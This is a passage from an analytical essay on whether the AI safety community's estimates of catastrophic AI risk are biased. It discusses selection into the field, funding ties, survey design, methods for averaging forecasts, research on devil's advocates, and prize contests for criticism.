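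A reader who trusts the group less will rely more on what she would have believed without it. If the group's estimate is 20%, she will move down from it if she would otherwise have said 1%, and up if she would have said 50%. Critics who treat like-mindedness as a reason to lower the estimate have usually started from a low figure of their own, which they need to justify separately.

Estimates near 0% or 100% are an exception, because there is more room for error on one side. An estimate of 99% can be far too high but only slightly too low. For the same reason, allowing for error raises very low estimates. If a sceptic's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 10%, the overall estimate should be about 1.1%.

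Election polls also share errors. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) separates the variance of polls from their bias, which they share because pollsters use similar methods and draw people from similar lists. Averaging more polls often can't remove this bias, according to *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025), because the same groups of people are hard for different pollsters to reach. National polls understated Barack Obama's lead in 2012, and polls in several swing states understated Donald Trump's support in 2016. Knowing that pollsters used similar methods would not have helped anyone predict which candidate the polls would understate.

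We can predict the direction of a shared error when we know what caused it. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. The temperature could be anything from 50 to 250, with no stated unit. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but the experimenters had warned them that it might not be. Most first guesses were too low, presumably because people were thinking of ordinary rooms, and a group's shared starting bias predicted its later error. Someone could have guessed the direction of the error from the odd scale, but not from the similarity of the four guesses alone.

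Salahshour and colleagues also added random errors to the guesses people saw from their group members. Groups spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value when everyone saw the same altered guess than when each person saw a different alteration. For the same reason, a wrong number in a widely read forecast about AI might do more damage than a hundred separate misreadings of a correct one.

People's predictions of each other's answers can also hint at the direction of the error. If researchers put a risk at 20% on average but expect their colleagues to average 18%, their private evidence probably points higher than the evidence they share, which would make the group's estimate too low. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) calculates the ideal correction by dividing the gap, here 2 points, by both the share of judges who have private evidence and the weight that evidence deserves. If it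 deserves half the weight, the corrected estimate is 24% when every judge has private evidence and 36% when only a quarter do.

Those two numbers are usually unknown, so Rilling proposes always correcting by twice the gap. This correction beat the plain average in all twelve experimental datasets, which covered tasks such as estimating calories and answering trivia questions. Researchers who already know each other's estimates would gain less from it.

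### Joining a field because of an estimate

The best argument that the community's shared error is upward comes from selection. Suppose 1,000 people judge how dangerous AI is on a scale where the right answer is 50. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Everyone whose estimate is above 60 goes to work on AI safety.

About 159 people do so, and their average is 65. For a cutoff c standard deviations above the mean, the average of those who pass it is

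**φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))**

standard deviations above the mean, where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of people beyond it. With c = 1, this is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.5. The new field is therefore 15 points too worried, although nobody exaggerated, nobody influenced anybody else, and the 1,000 people had no bias as a whole.

Selection also makes the field look more reliable than it is. The standard deviation among the 159 is about 4.5 points, compared with 10 among the original 1,000. An outsider who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the 159 more than a random sample of the same size, whose average would be close to 50.

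The size of the effect depends on the cutoff. If everyone above 40 joined, the field's average would be only about 53. Many people who work on AI safety think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing, so the real cutoff may be fairly low. People also choose careers for reasons such as pay, friends and an interest in mathematics, which weakens the link between their estimates and their decision to join.

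Members of the community can reply that people join because they know more. Suppose the right answer is 65, the people who have studied the subject say about 65, and everyone else says about 47. An outsider would see nearly the same two averages as in the first story, but now the experts are right and the public is too calm. We can't tell from Field's survey which story is true, because it doesn't show whether the experts' knowledge or their worry came first.

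We could learn more by asking people for an estimate before and after they study the subject. If future members already say 65 at the start, their later reading doesn't explain why they are more worried than others. If they start at 47 and rise to 65 after reading the best arguments on both sides, it is much more plausible that they are more worried because they know more. Earlier worry and later learning could each explain part of the difference, in which case the right correction is between zero and the full 15 points.

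Sceptics are also a selected group. In the first story, the 841 people who stayed out of the field average 47, so they are slightly too calm. If machine-learning researchers who worry about AI leave to work on safety, the colleagues they leave behind will seem to agree that there is little to worry about. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, for which expecting little change is usually right. A good forecaster who became convinced that AI was very dangerous might also have given up general forecasting to work on the problem.

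Consulting both sides doesn't automatically cancel these effects. The midpoint between 65 and 47 is 56, which is still too high because it gives 159 people the same total weight as 841. Published estimates may also be more selected than private ones, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom spend months estimating it, and journalists seldom ask them for a number.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

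In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Half of them gave figures between 14% and 50%, and nobody gave a figure below 5% or above 95%.

The question behind the 25% did not mention AI, and it counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Other respondents disagreed about whether handing the future to AI systems that share human values would count.

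The leaders also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of answers to a similar question about automating all work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The questions differed and AI progressed a lot between the surveys, but selection probably explains part of the gap. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to become an AI safety leader now, and people concerned with AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings.

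One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared the views of one cluster of effective altruist organisations, which in the critic's opinion represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers had also sent out memos, several of which argued for more work on the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that problem. The critic complained that the organisers would present this result as agreement among the field's leaders.

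An organiser conceded that the guest list was narrow in this way but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. Guests' own votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention, and many guests had probably answered before reading any. The published results also included a warning that people who work on these risks have usually already decided the risks are serious.

It is harder to say whether the guest list raised or lowered the 25% median. Another critic named several groups whose thinking falls outside the main cluster, including Yudkowsky's institute, the PauseAI campaign and academic machine-learning researchers. More guests from the first two would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. So the survey may overstate how worried AI experts in general are, but be roughly right, or even too low, for the AI safety community.

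### Money, alarm and caution

Critics of surveys like these also question who funds them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran it, was partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other groups that promote effective altruism.

A funder's views could affect such a survey through its questions or through who replies. If 40% of respondents give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and people who think so are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is about 18%. But a threefold difference seems too large here, because the survey's name, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, doesn't mention danger.

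Funding could have a larger effect on who is in the community. A donor who believes that AI is very dangerous will tend to support people who agree, even if the donor never asks anyone to change an estimate. An organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe would also find it awkward to announce that the catastrophe is very unlikely. Some people in AI safety think it is absurd to suggest that they raise the alarm for money, since for years the field was an unlikely way to get rich. This is a good reply to the charge that they are lying, but it is less effective against the suspicion that donors chose which sincere people could stay in the field.

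The field's founding arguments are another possible source of upward error. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to warn people, and their readers may remember a vivid account of how AI could destroy humanity better than a dull list of ways to prevent it. But the number of arguments for danger doesn't show that the community is biased, because we would also expect many such arguments if the danger were real.

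Other pressures lead people to state lower numbers than they believe. After two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities, a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that they had unintentionally given lower chances of transformative AI than they usually would. The commenter also recalls feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers. If many people in the field do this, the field's published estimates could be too low while its private ones are too high.

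Jobs at AI companies may have a similar effect. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a technical safety researcher at some employers can now start on about $1 million a year, including shares. An employee who concluded that the company's next model was too dangerous to build would have to argue against her own financial interest and her colleagues' work. Some Anthropic employees who hold its shares acknowledge that owning them may distort their judgment, while others say it makes little difference to their decisions.

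The money also reaches people who work elsewhere. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes effective altruists who joined AI companies, became rich from their shares and now give to effective altruist organisations, including some that evaluate those companies. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds.

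This money could bias judgments in both directions at once. Donors who made their fortunes at an AI company but worry about AI will probably prefer grantees who think AI in general is dangerous. The same grantees may hesitate to say that the donors' company is making things worse. A grantee could therefore overestimate the danger from AI as a whole and underestimate the danger from that company.

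In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. This criticism is about what effective altruists are prepared to do, and they could fail to oppose the industry even if their estimates of AI risk were exactly right. But if closeness to the industry also affects those estimates, it most likely makes them too low, since few people enjoy depending on a company they expect to cause a disaster. Critics who think the community exaggerates the risk would then need to adjust its estimates down, while critics who think the industry has captured it would need to adjust them up.

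Some people with these ties still speak out. Hubinger works at Anthropic and publicly puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself has warned could escape human control. But these few examples don't show what the others would say if their income didn't depend on AI.

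### Faster progress and greater danger

Experts and superforecasters have both underestimated how fast AI would improve. They may also underestimate the risk, but the speed of progress is only one part of a risk estimate. In the earlier example, a group estimated a total risk of 20%, based partly on an 80% chance that someone builds extremely capable AI this century. Even if the group became certain that someone would build it, the total would rise only to 25%.

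For many sceptics, the change would be even smaller. The median sceptic in the eight-week collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If such a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, and all of it depends on AI reaching that level, then certainty that AI will reach it would raise their estimate to only 0.13%.

Faster progress matters more if it changes the other parts of the estimate. Because there would be less time to prepare, the group in the example might put the chance that nobody could stop a harmful system at 70% instead of 50%. If it is also certain that someone will build one, the total would be 35%. But AI systems that are better than expected may also help researchers find and fix dangerous behaviour. If the chance that nobody could stop a harmful system fell to 30% instead, the total would be 15%, lower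 than before the surprise.

The summit survey suggests that even people in the field don't treat early AGI and high risk as the same thing. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Someone who suspects a shared error but doesn't know its direction can still consult a group with different views. The concerned and sceptical groups in the eight-week collaboration ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is

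(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

We can also average the logarithms of the odds, which gives the same result as Wood and colleagues' rescaled geometric mean. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. Averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying 4 by 832 and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

The first method halves the concerned group's estimate and multiplies the sceptics' estimate by 84. The second divides the concerned group's estimate by 12 and multiplies the sceptics' by 14. Both methods give the groups equal weight, so anyone who says that insiders should "meet the sceptics halfway" still has to explain which midpoint they mean.

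The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but has no idea which. For that person, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, which averages to about 10%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both groups have made errors that multiply the odds, so that one is as likely to be ten times too high as the other is to be ten times too low.

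Extreme answers also affect the methods very differently. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. In the 2022 tournament, the highest estimate of extinction from AI among 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding those who answered zero. People can hardly tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion by intuition, but the difference has a large effect on a log-odds average.

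Neither method is suitable if the groups have entirely separate evidence. Suppose both started from 1%, and the concerned group's evidence raised its estimate to 20% while the sceptics' evidence lowered theirs to 0.12%. Combining the evidence would give 2.9%. If they had reached those same estimates from 0.1%, each group's evidence would have raised its estimate, and the combined estimate would be 23%, higher than either group's own.

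The weights matter as well as the method:

| Weight on the sceptics | Ordinary average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The right weight for outsiders' estimates depends on how much the outsiders know and on whether their errors are unrelated to the insiders'. The sceptics in the collaboration knew the other side's arguments well, so giving them half the weight is defensible. A person who says 0.12% because the idea sounds like science fiction deserves much less weight, as does an outsider who learned about AI risk from the same books as the insiders.

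## Real dissent, assigned critics and prizes for criticism

Averaging in a sceptic's estimate changes a group's overall estimate but not its reasoning. To correct the reasoning, members have to hear objections and take them seriously. In a like-minded group, there may be nobody to raise them. One remedy is to appoint an objector. In 1587 the Catholic Church gave an official, the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Business schools later taught the technique to managers. Funders of AI safety work have instead offered prizes to anyone who could show that the funders were wrong.

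### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment she began in 1998 with three graduate students. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose any of eight ranges, up to "over $525,000", and everyone started below $150,000. The other members' messages were scripted. Two always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a large sum, or made exactly the same arguments as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

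Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether devil's advocates fail only because nobody knows what they really believe. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same objections in every group that had a critic. In some groups she was a sincere dissenter. In others the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew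 that she believed her own objections. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to believe her objections.

These experiments measured how people think, not how often they are right. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain, so the answers could not be scored for accuracy. Listing a more balanced set of thoughts also doesn't make someone more accurate if their first answer was already sound.

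*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment that compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. First, 201 employees and managers said privately which of several alternatives they favoured. The researchers then put them in groups of three that either agreed or were split, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and confidence was an important part of the explanation. People who know that a colleague disagrees are presumably less sure of themselves, so they still want to see the evidence against their view.

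Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. They divided the facts so that nobody could identify that candidate alone. Suppose candidate A has three strengths, each known to only one member, while candidate B has two that everyone knows about. Each member sees one strength for A and two for B, so all three prefer B until they pool their facts. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate before the discussion hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members disagreed chose the right one significantly more often, even when every member had started with a wrong answer.

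A dissenter can therefore help even when wrong, because people who have to defend different candidates mention facts that a unanimous group would leave out. These groups, however, had all the facts they needed. AI safety researchers may know things about particular systems that their colleagues don't, but no group has the facts that would settle the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

### When an assigned critic helps

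Older research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on them in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups performed better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on expert advice without any conflict. They report the same for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan.

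Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare assigned critics with different alternatives, and an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The rest may come from the errors that critics find. Nemeth kept the arguments the same, so her experiments isolate the effect of sincerity. In ordinary planning, an assigned critic may also find a mistake, such as a wrong sales figure, and pointing it out improves the plan whether or not she sincerely opposes it.

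Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied people's tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. The tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for members with doubts to keep voicing them, though this is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's finding that assigning the role weakens even a sincere objection.

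Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter, who risks the group's dislike and persists anyway, makes the others consider that they may be wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so even a challenger who is wrong frees other people to think for themselves. Role-players don't have this effect. They are only acting, so nobody can change their minds, and the others may use the time to rehearse their own case.

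Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book by Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, points out that a devil's advocate gains little by challenging the dominant view vigorously, and often doesn't do so. Sunstein and Hastie would rather have experts with different knowledge each present what they know.

In AI safety, assigned critics should therefore be most useful where they can demonstrate what they find. A red team, a group assigned to attack a system or plan, can show that a model's safeguards fail, and the failure is real whether or not the team expected it. An employee assigned to argue that the risk of extinction is only 0.1% can't demonstrate that she is right, and her colleagues may leave the meeting more confident in their own estimate of 20%.

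### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would improve its assumptions about AI. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed among the real possibilities that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". They wanted to know soon, because the answer would affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They published their probabilities and offered $500,000 for moving any of them far enough:

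| Claim | Current probability | Prize for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The $1.5 million prize was for moving the probability of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%. The prizes were the same in both directions, but arguing for less danger was easier. Lowering the 15% probability of catastrophe to 7% took evidence that divided the odds by 2.3, while raising it to 35% took evidence that tripled them. For the largest prize, the evidence had to divide the odds by 5.7 or multiply them by 17.

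The fund's staff would judge the entries, relying partly on people they trusted to tell them which deserved serious attention. As a check, a jury of superforecasters could recommend prizes for entrants the staff had passed over. This would have shown whether outsiders found different arguments convincing. But FTX went bankrupt within two months, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay out.

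The effective altruism criticism contest of the same year covered the whole movement, so only some of the entries were about AI. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, set aside $100,000 from a Future Fund programme. Most of the thirteen judges worked for or helped run organisations linked to effective altruism. Thirty-one of the 341 entries eventually shared $120,000. Nobody won the additional $100,000 offered for work likely to change the movement's course significantly.

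Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI will arrive. The report bases its forecast partly on comparing the computing power such AI needs with that of brains and of evolution. Lin questioned whether the AI methods of 2022 could produce transformative AI and whether evolution gives a reliable upper limit on the computing power needed. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay about nuclear scientists who wrongly believed they were in an arms race, a mistake that AI researchers could repeat. Lin's review makes the forecast less certain and Belfield's essay points out another danger, so neither is simply a reason to worry less.

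The clearest change of mind was about deworming, not AI. An entry that won $1,000 argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell had underestimated how much the benefits of deworming fade over time. GiveWell agreed that its estimate should be lower and said that an earlier correction would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. These critics could rerun a published calculation, which people who dispute an estimate of AI risk can seldom do.

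One judge, who read 170 of the entries, thinks fundamental criticism rarely persuades people when they read it. In the judge's view, it changes their minds over about three years, by which time they have forgotten where it came from. If this is right, a contest's success would be almost impossible to check.

Open Philanthropy then ran its own AI Worldviews Contest as a successor to the Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six winning essays, and an anonymous panel of its employees judged them. The panelists' own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two thirds of the mark depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one third on how well it clarified the concepts involved. There were 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI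 Worldviews Contest*, lists the winners:

| Prize | Winner | Argument or subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its safeguards |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptively aligned by default |
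| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Starting estimates of takeover risk from comparable classes of events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation probably poses no existential risk |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk neglect uncertainty about their inputs |

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow reason that people who expected AI to make them rich or kill them within 30 years would save less, which would push up interest rates. Rates showed no sign of this. Commenters replied that most investors had never seriously considered the possibility, and one doubted that rates would rise even if they had.

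The winners were more sceptical of the risk than the panel was. Schukraft told a commenter that this was unsurprising, since the judges wanted the best challenges to their own views. He also said that the winning essays had not collectively moved those views "a ton". The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. An essay by Marius Hobbhahn, which argued that AI could arrive sooner than Cotra's report suggested, did not win. The winners' scepticism is therefore weak evidence that the community's estimates are too high, but it counts against the idea that funders reward only alarm.

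Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft calls the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but it later recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's further research. The award and grants suggest that Open Philanthropy did not want only agreement, since the institute had published the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

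### How Bates arrived at 1.6%

Bates, who has a background in health economics, had already won $25,000 in the criticism contest for work on uncertainty in charity evaluation. The judges had doubted whether the lessons of that work applied to subjects where less is measured, and Bates wrote the AI essay partly to show that they did.

The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A low answer affects the product much more than a high one. If all six answers are 60%, the product is 4.7%. Changing one of them to 5% cuts it to 0.4%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

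About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates averaged them on the log-odds scale, which gave 1.6%.

One commenter objected that the right summary of the results is their ordinary average, 9.7%. The same choice of method arose with the concerned and sceptical groups' 20% and 0.12%, which combine to 10% with an ordinary average and 1.7% with the other method. Bates took the approach from a paper on why we see no aliens, where it makes more sense. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, however, needs the ordinary average.

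Another commenter thought the main mistake was to treat the answers to different steps as independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance, for a combined chance of 1%, and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance, for a combined chance of 81%. The average of their combined chances is 41%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step gives 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, which average 25%. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, Bates's method lowered the estimate in the same way.

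Bates applied a standard tool from another discipline to the subject, and readers who knew the subject found problems with how it worked there. Bates wrote the essay for the Future Fund's prize. It would have qualified for $1.5 million if it had convinced the fund's judges that the probability was below 3%. Open Philanthropy's judges gave it $25,000 as a useful challenge.

### Sincere entrants, community judges

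The Catholic Church abolished the traditional role of devil's advocate in 1983. Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health that when the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens believed his argument, but the Church decided it was irrelevant.

Many people who enter contests for criticism of AI risk estimates believe what they write, which gives a prize an advantage over devil's advocacy. But the people whose beliefs they criticise decide which criticism is good. Some entrants are also playing a role, since Vaintrob and colleagues invited people to make the strongest reasonable case against an idea even if they didn't believe it, provided they disclosed this. Judges can also admire an essay without engaging with it further, whereas Nemeth's dissenter kept objecting for eight rounds.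 An adversarial collaboration comes closer to that sustained dissent, though the one on AI risk changed few minds.

*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, an entry that won $1,000, argues that the organisers welcomed criticism of effective altruism's tactics but discouraged objections to its basic assumptions, such as utilitarianism. It also warns that asking for constructive criticism silences people who see a problem but have no solution. Many of the judges disagreed with the essay and gave it a prize anyway, which counts a little against its thesis. But a reader who went through summaries of the 31 winners found only four that criticised effective altruism itself.

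Open Philanthropy's rules may have had a similar effect. The judges looked mainly for changes in their own beliefs about the probability of human extinction, so someone who thinks that nobody should put a probability on it would have had trouble impressing them. Venkatesh Rao's complaint that the community questions its numbers more readily than its models applies here too.

The organisers have a reasonable case. Vaintrob and colleagues argue that careful criticism is scarce because it is often thankless, and that charities need it because they can't tell from profits and losses when they are failing. At least two judges read every entry, no judge had a veto, and the organisers asked judges to step aside if a conflict of interest would affect their judgment. The organisers also wanted to hear if the movement was too cautious or too conventional. Beckstead and colleagues judged their own prize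 because they wanted to correct their own probabilities, and only they could say which arguments had done so. Knowledgeable judges can also recognise outdated objections. The judge who read 170 entries complained that almost all the academic papers addressed a version of effective altruism that was years old.

Funders could learn more from another prize if each judge published a probability before and after reading the entries and named the arguments that changed it. Commenters on the 2023 results complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had found convincing. An outside jury could also rank the same entries separately, which would show how much the results depend on who is judging.

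### What dissent costs insiders and outsiders

An AI safety researcher who publicly concludes that the risk from AI is negligible may lose a grant, a job and some friends. A prize of $25,000 is not much compensation for risking a career. Vaintrob and colleagues quote William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who warned against a movement in which people must hold certain beliefs to get funding. They allowed anonymous entries to their contest, and at least three of the winners used account names containing the word "anonymous".

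An outside economist who thinks the subject is silly risks much less by saying so, and her colleagues may well agree with her. But to tell the judges something new, she has to read a large literature, much of it on internet forums, and she is unlikely to be paid for it. Open Philanthropy's contest paid an average of $1,667 per entry, and the criticism contest paid an average of $352. She also has more trouble getting the judges' attention if they rely on people they trust to tell them what to read.

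Someone who gives up a lot to disagree is probably sincere. A safety researcher who stops worrying about AI, or a machine-learning professor who starts to worry among sceptical colleagues, is therefore worth listening to more carefully than someone who repeats what their friends think, though either could be wrong. Funders could make dissent easier for insiders by guaranteeing a critic's grant for a fixed period whatever she concludes, and for outsiders by paying for the work in advance, which the organisers of the criticism contest offered to consider.
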